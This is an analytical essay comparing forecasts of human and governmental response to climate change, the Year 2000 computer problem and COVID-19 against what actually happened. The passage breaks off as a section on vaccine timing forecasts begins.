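Extending the trends of 2014 would have underestimated countries' current climate pledges, while treating the 1.5 °C goal as a prediction would have overestimated them. RELX's *COP30 at a Glance* reports a UN climate secretariat calculation that, if countries keep their latest pledges, global greenhouse gas emissions in 2035 will be about 12% below the 2019 level. Before Paris, the projection for 2035 was a rise of 20 to 48%. The governments at Belém recognised that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires a cut of 60% by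 2035.

Optimists have most often been wrong about whether governments would carry out their commitments. The IPCC had indicated that developed countries needed to cut emissions to 25–40% below the 1990 level by 2020, and the UNFCCC records that the governments admitted they had not done so. Current policies lead to 2.6 °C of warming by Climate Action Tracker's estimate, or 2.9 °C in the Medium scenario, while fully implemented pledges lead to 2.3–2.5 °C. Broken or unfinished promises therefore account for 0.1 to 0.6 °C, depending on which estimates are compared. The American carbon price failed at an earlier stage, because Congress never committed to it, but the companies that planned for it also mistook an announced intention for a likely event.

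The response so far has been partial, which is the case that the simple formula for all-things-considered risk handles worst. If the starting point is 3.5 °C of warming and the goal is 2 °C, lowering expected warming by 0.6 or 0.7 °C covers 40 to 47% of the distance. That does not remove most of the danger, so by a strict definition there has been no adequate response. But a forecaster who therefore set the response to zero would have been badly wrong about the climate of 2100.

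The error would be larger still for catastrophic warming because, as Ord observes, much of the existential risk lies in the worst cases, which lower emissions make rarer. In the old highest scenario, warming was more likely than not to pass 4 °C by 2100. In the Medium scenario, the chance is below 5% by 2100 but rises to about one in four by 2150, because the world is still emitting about 34 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2100. Some of the risk that seems to have gone has therefore only moved into the next century.

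## Forecasts of readiness for the Year 2000 computer problem

Unlike emissions targets, which governments can replace with later ones, the Year 2000 problem had a fixed deadline. Computers that stored years as two digits would misread the date on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the day passed with only minor trouble. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was little to prevent. Countries that started late came through about as well as the United States and Britain, and both sides cite this as evidence.

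### The fault and its deadline

In the early 1960s computer memory cost about a dollar per character, so programmers stored 1968 as 68 and had the computer assume the 19. Hardly any of them expected their programs to be running in 2000. Later programmers often kept the short format because their software had to exchange data with older software. In the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in February 1999, American senators illustrated the fault with the period from July 1998 to July 2005, which is seven years. A program that keeps only the last two digits calculates

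05 − 98 = −93

and if it then drops the minus sign, it charges 93 years of interest on a seven-year loan.

Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), he explains that programmers could expand every stored year to four digits, which was a lasting but expensive solution. They could also leave the data alone and add a rule, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. A program subtracting 98 from 05 would then treat them as 1998 and 2005 and get 7. The rule was cheaper, but this version stops working in 2020.

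Software projects often run late, so a forecaster in 1998 had good reason to expect many organisations to miss the deadline. Young (2000), in *Reflection on Y2K*, guessed that more than half of companies had started at least a year too late. He had managed such projects for most of the previous three years and found it remarkable that the firms that started late still finished. Because the deadline could not move, their employees worked overtime.

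The Year 2000 problem was easier than climate change in one respect. A company that repaired its own computers kept most of the benefit, so it had little reason to wait for others to act.

### What forecasters expected

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, published the most quoted rankings. The Senate Special Committee reported the firm's forecasts from the autumn of 1998. In the best-prepared countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, Gartner expected 15% of companies and government agencies to have at least one failure in a system they could not operate without. The figure was 33% for France, Italy and Spain, 50% for Germany and Japan, and 66% for Russia and China. Jim Duggan, a research director at the firm, put the worldwide figure at about 40%, according to Computerworld's *Japan China face Y2K crunch*.

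These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because Gartner expected only one failure in ten to last more than three days. If half of a country's organisations had one failure each, 5% of all its organisations would have had one that long. The percentages also combine forecasts of how much repair work organisations would finish and of what would happen to the systems they left unrepaired, and a reader cannot separate the two.

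Howard Rubin, an American computer scientist, tried to measure the repair work alone. He scored each country's progress against its schedule, with 1.00 meaning on time. The United States scored 0.87, and the 20 countries he listed averaged 0.82. He thought a project that fell 25% behind could hardly ever catch up. His ranking differed from Gartner's. He put Germany (0.84) ahead of Italy (0.79), whereas Gartner had them the other way round, and he scored Russia at 0.83, only slightly behind the countries Gartner rated best. The senators viewed all such forecasts "with some skepticism" because consultants would not reveal the client data behind them.

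The Senate Special Committee was more pessimistic about preparations for the Year 2000 problem than about the damage it would cause. In the summary of its report, the committee predicted that the federal government would not repair and test all its critical systems in time, and cited a survey in which more than 40% of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing. But it thought a long nationwide blackout was unlikely and had no data to suggest economic or social collapse. It expected some disruptions at home, a few of them perhaps significant, and possibly worse ones abroad.

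The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, had sounded more alarming at a hearing in October 1998, recorded in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999). He said the problem could deal a "devastating blow" to the world economy if Gartner was right and nobody did anything in the remaining 450 days. This was a warning meant to make people act. At the same hearing, Senator Susan Collins made an unusually optimistic forecast of the response, saying she expected small businesses to solve the problem.

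The books that predicted collapse relied on connections between systems. eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* (2005), a hostile opinion piece, credits Ed Yourdon's *Time Bomb 2000* with popularising the idea that failure probabilities add up. If a factory depends on ten systems and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten work is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 65%. The calculation is correct, but the factory stops for long only if its staff also cannot repair the fault or work around it. Predictions of collapse therefore included a forecast that people would respond badly, which readers could easily overlook.

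GCN's *Cautions still run high over systems readiness* (1999) reported that by September 1999 the senators had changed their minds and considered the federal government's preparations well under control, although eight states and Washington, D.C., were not ready to run federal programmes.

| Forecast | Danger or response? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, autumn 1998: a critical failure in 15% to 66% of organisations, depending on the country | Both, in one number | Few reported failures, and no visible gap between the best and worst groups |
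| Rubin, by early 1999: projects 25% behind schedule can hardly recover | Response | Many late starters finished |
| Bennett, October 1998: a "devastating blow" if nobody acts | Danger | People acted |
| Collins, October 1998: small businesses will solve the problem | Response | Few reported failures, and no count of repairs |
| Senate Special Committee, February 1999: federal agencies will not finish in time | Response | Work well in hand by September |
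| Yourdon: widespread failures in connected systems | Danger, with a weak response assumed | No widespread failures |

### What happened and what it cost

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports hundreds of computer problems since New Year's Day but no serious disruption. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a while. The committee thought nobody would ever know the full extent of the problems, because companies and governments had no reason to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had found incidents in many of them.

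The quiet New Year doesn't disprove Gartner's count of failures, because failures could go unnoticed. Before 2000, more than 70% of American companies surveyed said they had already had Year 2000 glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. But Gartner's ranking implied that Russian organisations would do more than four times as badly as American ones, and nothing in the reports from either country supports that.

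Gartner's forecast of $600 billion in worldwide spending was probably too high. Its later estimate, given by Young, was $300 billion, and the highest estimate the senators quoted was $500 billion. Thomas says, however, that the worldwide figures are not well supported by evidence. Young also gives the US government's figure for its own agencies, $8.34 billion.

One reason may be that repairs became cheaper. Thomas reports that experts in 1996 estimated that repairing a line of code cost one or two dollars and expected the cost to pass four dollars by 1998, but that automated tools cut it to a few cents. Young, writing six months after the event, recalled disappointing tools and increasingly expensive contractors. Both may be right, since prices could have differed between firms and from year to year.

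Forecasters also overestimated the danger from embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and medical equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2–3% of them to fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%. A British government brochure that Thomas cites put the world total of embedded systems at about 7 billion in 1996. At 2%, 140 million would have been faulty, compared with 70,000 at 0.001%.

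### Quiggin's case for repairing less

The Australian economist John Quiggin was among the few who predicted a quiet New Year in print. His sceptical newspaper columns began in November 1998, and one from September 1999 was titled "Y2k bug may never bite". In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent preparing for the bug. He thinks that, except in a few critical systems, they should have repaired each fault when it appeared, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

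He points out that computers fail all the time and that organisations are used to coping. Engineers provide backups where a failure would be intolerable, and they design equipment such as railway gates to move to the safe position when the power goes off. A chip that depended critically on the date would have failed as soon as somebody changed its battery. The test results for embedded chips support this point.

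Quiggin also argues from evidence available before the deadline. Many programs process future dates, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so some faults were bound to show early. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999 and 65% on or after 1 January 2000. Quiggin says that nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, and that the best estimate for 2000 was therefore also zero.

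This argument is good but not quite as strong as it looks. If forecasters should have expected three critical failures in 1999, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none. On the same basis, they should have expected five or six in 2000, which is still far from collapse. But the argument depends on Gartner's guess about the timing, and 1999 was quiet partly because organisations had already repaired many systems. Even so, there were some failures that year. In December, card machines across Britain began rejecting valid cards because they looked four working days ahead, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

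Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives. Managers who recommended waiting would gain little if they were right, but would be blamed and perhaps sued if a system failed. Recommending that everything be repaired was safe for them, because if no major failures followed, the repairs would seem to have worked. Quiggin thinks this pressure was strongest in the United States and other English-speaking countries, where people sue for damages more often.

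People who did the repairs agree that liability mattered. Young says that some companies did not start in earnest until their directors learned that they could be personally liable. Thomas recalls that by 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve accounts without proof that critical systems would work. So forecasters could have estimated the strength of the response by looking at legal and accounting rules, which were public long before most of the repairs.

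### Thomas's case that the faults were real

Thomas's best evidence comes from tests in which engineers set a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a Michigan car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor.

The food company Kraft published the results of testing 832 of the controllers that ran its production lines. It found that 83 of them (10%) used dates, and that three of those 83 (about 4%) had faults that would have mattered in 2000. Quiggin could argue that more than 99% of the controllers had no such fault. Kraft could reply that it would have had to stop any line it could not monitor safely, and that it did not know which three controllers were faulty until it had tested them all.

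Thomas's firm sold these repairs, and he took several examples from press reports and websites, so his account warrants some caution. But he also says that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to win business, which someone merely defending his trade would not say.

His most serious example is a fault that nobody repaired in time. From January 2000 a computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, giving more than 150 of them wrong screening results for Down's syndrome. Some women who should have had further tests were told they did not need them. The hospitals found out only when a health visitor noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition in Yorkshire. "Fix on failure" works only if somebody notices the failure, and a wrong number that looks plausible can go unnoticed for months.

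Quiggin also argued that earlier leap years, which cause similar errors, had produced no trouble worth reporting. Thomas cites a counterexample from 31 December 1996, when software at an aluminium plant subtracted the 366 days it had counted from 366, got zero where it needed a positive number, and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time and overrode the program by hand, avoiding the expense the first plant had incurred by fixing on failure.

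In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepts that programmers in large organisations had to repair critical systems and did so successfully. He still objects to the spending by everyone else, including offices that checked whether their microwave ovens were ready. He and Thomas now differ mainly over how much of the $300 billion went to systems that mattered, and no government has carried out the audit that could answer that.

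### The countries that started late

Italy is the most useful case because it was rich and had many computers. It appointed a coordinator in late 1998, but for several months he had no office, staff or budget. When he asked the main utilities about their repairs, they told him, "It's been fixed." Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports hearing at a January 2000 conference of Year 2000 managers that multinational companies had been working with the utilities and other suppliers they depended on. Apparently no one had told the government. Shell, for example, ran training seminars and shared information about which systems were vulnerable.

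Late starters could also copy other people's repairs. According to Umpleby, only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, water networks and gas pipelines. Once a manufacturer had found a fault in one model, every owner of that model could find out what to repair. In Russia and Ukraine, American and European organisations helped local engineers repair essential equipment, and operators ran some power plants by hand.

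The Senate committee found that most repairs abroad were temporary. Many organisations set their computers' clocks back so that the date would not reach 2000.

Quiggin rejects these explanations. He says the claim that late starters had fewer computers is absurd for Italy, and that countries with older software should have had worse trouble. He finds it inconsistent to say that engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one and also that Italy could borrow the results. If borrowing worked, he argues, Australia should have waited and borrowed too.

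He is right about Italy's computers. The point about borrowing is weaker, because a list of faulty models greatly reduces the number of devices anyone has to check. Australia might have saved money by waiting, but not every country could wait, since somebody had to find the faults and develop the tools first.

Estimates of spending show that the late starters did work on their systems. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 from the International Data Corporation, a market research firm. The official international centre divided these by each country's number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many digital systems it had. The United States, which led the effort, spent about $195 per line, compared with $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The gap in total spending was larger, because American organisations had done most of their work before 1999.

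A better test would be organisations that did nothing and used software written only for them, so that nobody else's repairs could reach them. Nobody tracked such organisations. Many American small businesses, the nearest group, had planned no action, and few reported failures. The US president's council on the problem explained that businesses tend not to report faults they can fix quickly. Quiggin observes that this means fixing systems only when they failed worked for these businesses. Their experience is his strongest evidence, though small firms probably relied mostly on standard software that its makers had already corrected.

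### Judging the response without knowing the danger

As with the city that escaped flooding, the outcome is weak evidence of how large the danger was. Someone who put the danger at 50% and was 95% sure that repairs would remove it gave a quiet New Year the same 97.5% chance as someone who put the danger at 2.5% and expected no useful response. We also can't tell from the outcome whether the warnings prompted repairs that prevented the failures or were wrong from the start.

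Forecasts of the repair work are easier to judge, because they can be compared with the work people did. The senators were too pessimistic about federal agencies. They later said that forecasters may have underestimated several things abroad, including the work done in the last two months of 1999. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, recalled in January 2000, after it had succeeded, that about 120 countries had sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and that half of the delegates probably weren't sure why they were there. He said that more than 170 countries sent delegates in June 1999, and that nearly all had started a serious national effort by then. ESJ's *Y2K World Status Update* (1999), published that June, found that the least prepared countries had made little progress. Both accounts could be true, since a national effort can begin months before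 it repairs much.

Late starters on Year 2000 repairs had better tools than early ones, along with lists of known faults and suppliers who had already corrected their products. This learning was possible because the same date fault occurred in millions of programs. Forecasters like Rubin seem to have assumed instead that a late starter would need as much time per repair as an early one. Analysts made a similar mistake about solar panels when they did not allow for prices falling as production grew. Forecasts of execution should therefore account for whether early work makes later work easier.

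Where forecasters got their information also mattered. By November 1999 American officials had learned from multinational companies that foreign utilities were in good shape, and decided not to evacuate the families of embassy staff or store large amounts of emergency supplies abroad. That month Taskforce 2000, a British business group, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Umpleby says that when journalists were asked why they had not publicised the reassuring findings, they replied that good news is no news. The private forecast was more accurate than the public one, as it had been for nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

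Engineers could have measured the danger before repairs, at least for individual systems. Organisations ran thousands of tests with their clocks set forward, but few published the results because they feared lawsuits and competitors. In October 1998, Congress tried to encourage disclosure by limiting the liability of companies that reported their readiness in good faith. If regulators had collected test results from a random sample of systems before anyone repaired them, they could have estimated how many would have failed without repairs. Without that estimate, a forecaster can use the Year 2000 problem as evidence of how fast organisations work towards a fixed date when their directors fear being sued, but not as an example of an averted catastrophe.

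## Forecasts of how governments and the public would react to COVID-19

Unlike the Year 2000 problem, the next pandemic had no known date, but by 2019 health officials had spent years planning for one, and researchers had ranked countries by how ready they were. These plans and rankings were implicit forecasts of how governments would respond. The best-prepared Western governments acted later than these forecasts implied, but did much more once they started.

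### The preparedness ranking of 2019

In October 2019, two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent outbreaks, detect them and respond quickly, and on the strength of their health systems, their compliance with international norms and their exposure to biological threats. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The world average was 40.2, and even high-income countries averaged only 51.9.

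Several early comparisons found that the scores predicted outcomes poorly. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* reports no correlation between countries' scores and either how quickly they detected the virus or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reaches the same conclusion for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using data from mid-2020. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published comparisons concluded that the index had failed, and some found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

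The result depends on when the deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison for the main European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with lower death rates, as the index's makers would have expected. At that point, the scores accounted for about 30% of the variation in death rates.

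Under-reporting in other countries is one reason high-scoring countries look worse than they were. Suppose one country loses 1,000 people per million and records 90% of the deaths, while another loses 2,000 and records 30%. The official figures are 900 and 600, so the country with twice the death rate seems to have done better. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, published in 2024, finds that better-prepared countries recorded their infections and deaths more fully. After correction for this, higher scores went with lower rates. However, the study used the 2021 edition of the index, whose makers had already seen how countries coped, so it does not test a forecast made in advance.

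The other distortion comes from age differences between countries. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) used estimates of the risk at each age to calculate that 11.8 of every 1,000 infected people would die in Britain and about 4.6 worldwide. The British figure is higher mainly because Britons are older. A country like Britain could therefore limit infections better than average and still lose more people.

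These corrections support using the index as a rough guide to capacity, but they don't justify its top two rankings. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* that the large differences in excess deaths between countries are still not fully explained. One plausible reason is that laboratories, hospitals and emergency laws are better evidence of what a government can do than of whether its leaders will act promptly. The National Planning Association had the same difficulty in 1960, when it used industrial strength to predict which countries would build nuclear weapons.

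British officials made the same misjudgement about themselves. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an official investigation chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decisions. In the Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), Hallett concludes that all four UK governments failed to see how urgent the threat was in early 2020. She attributes this partly to misleading assurances from the health department and to a widespread belief that the country was well prepared, which was an overconfident forecast of its response.

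### What the influenza guidance left out

Governments had mostly planned for influenza. The most recent international advice was the World Health Organization's *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures* (2019), written to help countries draw up national plans. It recommended measures according to how severe the pandemic was, from hand washing in any pandemic to closing workplaces in an extraordinary one, and listed others that it did not recommend in any circumstances.

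| Measure | WHO's advice for an influenza pandemic, 2019 | What governments did in spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing borders | Not recommended | Most countries restricted entry |
| Quarantine of people exposed to the virus | Not recommended | Britain asked the whole household of a sick person to stay at home for 14 days |
| Contact tracing | Not recommended | South Korea relied on it heavily |
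| Closing schools | In a severe pandemic | Most countries closed them nationwide |
| Closing workplaces | In an extraordinary pandemic | Many countries closed all but essential ones |
| Ordering healthy people to stay at home | Not on the list | Italy from 9 March, Britain from 23 March |

WHO's advice was less absolute than its table of recommendations suggests, since WHO said in the same document that small island nations might consider closing their borders in a severe pandemic. The advice was also written for influenza, which usually makes people ill within about two days of infection, leaving hardly any time to find their contacts. COVID-19 took about five days, so tracing and quarantine had a better chance of working.

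WHO objected to travel restrictions on medical grounds, but also because its experts thought that bans would probably have prohibitive economic consequences and that communities might not accept them. The guidance therefore included a forecast of how people would respond, and governments and voters proved far more willing to accept the bans and their economic consequences than the experts had expected. WHO's view of the evidence has changed little. Its influenza guideline, WHO (2026), still advises against closing borders, but makes the recommendation conditional and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

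The UK Covid Inquiry found that none of the country's four governments had adequately prepared for a national lockdown or seriously examined its likely effects on the workforce, vulnerable people and children out of school. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the hearings that locking down all of society by law was "not something which had previously been used", as *Britain locked down too late, Professor Chris Whitty tells Covid inquiry* (2023) reports.

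The closures of 2020 had a partial precedent in 1918, when some American cities closed schools, churches and bars. In the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009, governments let the virus spread and tried to limit the harm. Planners who extrapolated from those three pandemics would have expected something similar in 2020. But those viruses were much less deadly than the 1918 virus, so the responses may show only how governments react to mild pandemics.

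### Compliance in Imperial College's model

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, and his team published *Report 9*, a study that helped change British policy (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020). *Report 9* simulated the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States, using a model in which people lived in households and met others at school, at work or in the community. The team calculated that if neither governments nor the public responded, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

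Critics have often cited these totals as failed predictions, but Ferguson and his colleagues called the scenario unlikely. They wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. The 510,000 deaths were a warning, and the team's response forecast lay in the assumptions about how people would follow the rules:

- 70% of households would keep a sick member at home for seven days, cutting that person's contacts outside the household by 75%.
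- 50% of households would stay at home for 14 days when one member fell ill.
- 75% of people over 70 would follow advice to keep away from others.
- Under general social distancing, the whole population would cut its contacts outside home, school and work by 75%, and its contacts at work by 25%.

The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team described its assumptions as largely pessimistic. It also assumed that only two thirds of infected people would have symptoms clear enough to isolate. Isolating the sick would then remove at most ⅔ × 70% × 75%, or about 35%, of infected people's contacts outside the home, so the team concluded that no single measure would be enough. Nine days later, its *Planning Scenarios* (2020) added a "good compliance" case in which 75% of households kept to quarantine instead of 50%.

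The course of the epidemic gives a rough check on the total effect. The team estimated in March that, early in the epidemic, each infected person passed the virus to an average of 2.4 others, but by 25 March it found that 2.8 fitted the deaths and intensive-care numbers better. Infections shrink only when that average falls below 1, which requires cutting transmission by at least 58% from a starting point of 2.4, or 64% from 2.8. Infections did fall in the spring lockdown, and immunity can't have contributed much, because fewer than one in ten people in Britain had caught the virus even by the end of the year. So the public must have reduced risky contact by something like two thirds, which few planners in 2019 would have thought possible.

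This check doesn't show whether half of all households complied with quarantine, or whether some rules made up for poor compliance with others. It also covers a period when the government had gone beyond the simulated measures. The largest simulated package stopped short of a full lockdown, which Britain ordered a week after the report.

People seem to have complied less consistently with advice alone. Britain introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March. A letter from the following weekend, quoted in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*, complained that shopping areas in London were busy and that people either found the advice unclear or ignored it. This is an impression from one city, but it helps to explain why ministers imposed compulsory restrictions the next day.

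With all four main measures in place, the team projected between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, depending on how infectious the virus was and how early the restrictions began. But the United Kingdom had more than 75,000 deaths by the end of 2020.

### Whether the public would tire of restrictions

Until mid-March 2020, British officials argued against strict measures partly because they doubted that people would keep to them. On 9 March Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said at a press conference that if the government acted too early, people would "understandably get fatigued". Three days later Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, similarly argued that if people could tolerate restrictions for only a few weeks, the government should impose them at the peak.

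Behavioural scientists objected at once. *Behavioral Fatigue* (Harvey, 2020) reports that by 16 March, 681 of them had signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence for "behavioural fatigue". The government published none. On 13 March, the minutes of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, had recorded that the evidence about quarantine was "not strong but the effect is intuitive", and that there was no comparable evidence for social distancing.

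Nobody has admitted to being the source of the idea of behavioural fatigue. Suspicion fell on the Behavioural Insights Team, which advises the government on influencing behaviour, but it denied responsibility and said that SAGE's behavioural subgroup was not the source either. Robert West, a member of that subgroup, said that no such phenomenon exists in behavioural science (Wood, 2020, *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'*). An unnamed official told journalists that Whitty had drawn on his experience of patients who don't finish their prescriptions. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, cites the fatigue advice as an example of how having several behavioural teams left nobody accountable.

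Harvey searched research on earlier epidemics for evidence on whether people stop taking precautions over time. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, 13 surveys in Hong Kong found that social distancing declined over the months, but people's fear of infection declined too, which may explain the change. In Canada, some people quarantined for SARS in 2003 stayed at home longer than they had to. Hurricane evacuation may be a parallel, because people who have fled several hurricanes that never arrived become less willing to leave. But evacuating doesn't make a hurricane less likely, whereas staying at home reduces infections, which gives people who know this a reason to continue.

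Harvey's conclusion that behavioural fatigue is not real goes further than his evidence supports. Earlier in the same article, he said the direct evidence for or against it was too weak to guide policy. He had also signed the open letter. He defines fatigue narrowly, as like a tired muscle that recovers with rest. But a minister needs to know whether compliance will fall, whatever the cause, so a decline due to fading fear would matter just as much. The Hong Kong surveys therefore support the officials a little more than Harvey allows.

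Even so, the prospect of fatigue was a reason to lock down early, because delay would make the lockdown longer. Ferguson's team estimated that infections doubled every five days in the early epidemic, which means they grew about 2.6-fold in a week. If infections halved every two weeks under lockdown, to use an illustrative figure, it would take nearly three extra weeks of lockdown to undo one week's delay.

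The officials' forecast also influenced the response it was about. A warning can prompt action that prevents the predicted harm, but this forecast led officials to delay asking the public to follow restrictions, because they expected people to tire of them. Ministers may have had other reasons for the delay. Some writers attribute it to Prime Minister Boris Johnson's libertarian views and suggest that fatigue was an excuse. Harvey thought that only an official inquiry could establish whether fatigue was a mistaken belief or an excuse.

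### What experts and the public expected in April

Three weeks into the lockdown, Recchia and his co-authors asked for forecasts that they could later score. They received answers from 2,086 members of the British public and 140 British experts, almost all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were recruited through social media and were mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Each participant gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

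| United Kingdom, to 31 December 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| People infected | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |

The experts' forecasts were too low on all three British questions, though less so than the public's on deaths and infections. The experts were nearly right about how deadly the virus was. Their larger error was underestimating how far it would spread, which depended on how people and governments would behave. The public expected far too few infections and far too high a death rate among those infected, and these errors partly cancelled out in its forecasts of total deaths.

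Both groups were also overconfident. The actual number of deaths fell within the stated range for 36% of the experts and 10% of the public, though about 75% of the ranges should have contained it. Numerate members of the public did only slightly better, at 16%.

The survey didn't include questions about which restrictions would be in force or how long people would obey them, so we have to infer what respondents expected from their death forecasts. Someone who forecast 30,000 deaths by December probably expected the lockdown to bring the epidemic under control and later measures to keep it there. That is too much confidence in the response, the opposite of sleepwalk bias. But the first wave alone killed more than 30,000 people, so some of the error came from underestimating how many were already infected in April.

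People also underestimated deaths in a German survey that Recchia's team describes. In mid-March, they estimated how many people would die of COVID-19 in Germany by the end of the year, and the actual count passed their median estimate 16 days later. Published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa instead overestimated deaths. Even among the seven that the forecasters considered best cases, four predicted more deaths than occurred. A large international effort helped to contain Ebola, so these forecasts are more plausible examples of sleepwalk bias than anything in the April survey.

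Forecasters may do better when they look only a few weeks ahead. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises studies that compared people's short-term forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom with those of computer models. People tended to be better at predicting cases, while the combined models were better at predicting deaths. This may be because cases respond quickly to changes in rules and behaviour, which people can follow in the news, while deaths follow from infections that have already happened.

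### A late start and a large response

Britain was slow to act mainly because officials didn't recognize the size of the epidemic. Ferguson's team estimated that restrictions take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers. Infections that double every five days grow 7-fold in two weeks and 18-fold in three, so the patients officials could count reflected a much smaller epidemic than the one they faced. According to Pym's BBC report on the Inquiry, *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, containment had failed by 12 March, but scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread. Whitty also didn't want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment.

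Not everyone was ignorant. Counsel told a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that on 10 March Ferguson sent a paper on the timing of restrictions to an adviser in the prime minister's office, and was extremely keen for Johnson to see it. Italy had locked down the day before, but the UK still planned to use milder measures to shape the epidemic into a manageable wave. The BBC reports that Vallance has since said scientists were "wrong" to think they could do this with precision.

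New Zealand and Britain both announced lockdowns on 23 March 2020, but New Zealand did so at an earlier stage of its outbreak. It had about 100 confirmed cases and no deaths, while Britain had thousands of cases and more than 300 deaths. New Zealand had come 35th in the 2019 ranking.

Hallett calls the British response "too little, too late". From modelling, she concludes that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Ferguson had earlier estimated that locking down a week sooner would have saved 20,000 lives. Hallett adds that with even earlier restrictions, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

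Others dispute how much lockdowns achieved. UnHerd (2025), in an opinion piece published the day after the report, accuses the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on deaths and cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) that estimated lockdowns reduced deaths by only about 3%. The two figures measure different things. The Inquiry's figure is a model's estimate of the deaths caused by one week's delay while infections were growing fast. Studies that compare places with and without stay-at-home orders estimate the effect of the order beyond what people were already doing, which will be small if most had already stopped going out. Such comparisons are also difficult because governments tended to lock down where the epidemic was worst and usually introduced several measures at once.

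This dispute concerns the effect of the response more than its size. If the critics are right that compulsion added little, the public must have changed its behaviour a great deal without being forced, a change that was also missing from the plans of 2019. Either way, governments and the public did far more than the pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 would have suggested. They kept it up, on and off, until vaccines arrived, which was sooner than Ferguson's team had assumed.

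The autumn of 2020 is a better test of why Britain was late to lock down the first time. *Report 9* had projected that infections would rise again once restrictions were relaxed and reach a larger peak later in the year. The Inquiry found that none of the four governments had paid enough attention to a second wave. By the autumn, ministers knew how quickly infections could grow and that the public would obey a lockdown. On 21 September SAGE put a short lockdown at the top of its list of measures to consider immediately, but Johnson did not impose a lockdown in England until 5 November. Doubts about whether the public would comply can't explain much of that second delay, so they may not have been the main reason for the first.

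## Forecasts of when COVID-19 vaccines would arrive

Restrictions could slow the epidemic but not end it, so governments also needed a vaccine. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced on 9 November 2020 that their vaccine had worked in a large trial. Britain authorised it on 2 December, the United States on 11 December and the European Union on 21 December.

During the summer and autumn of 2020, several groups published forecasts of when COVID-19 vaccines would arrive. These forecasts are easier to check than those about lockdowns because they gave dates or probabilities and the outcomes were known within months. Nearly all of them predicted that vaccines would arrive later than they did.

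### What forecasters expected

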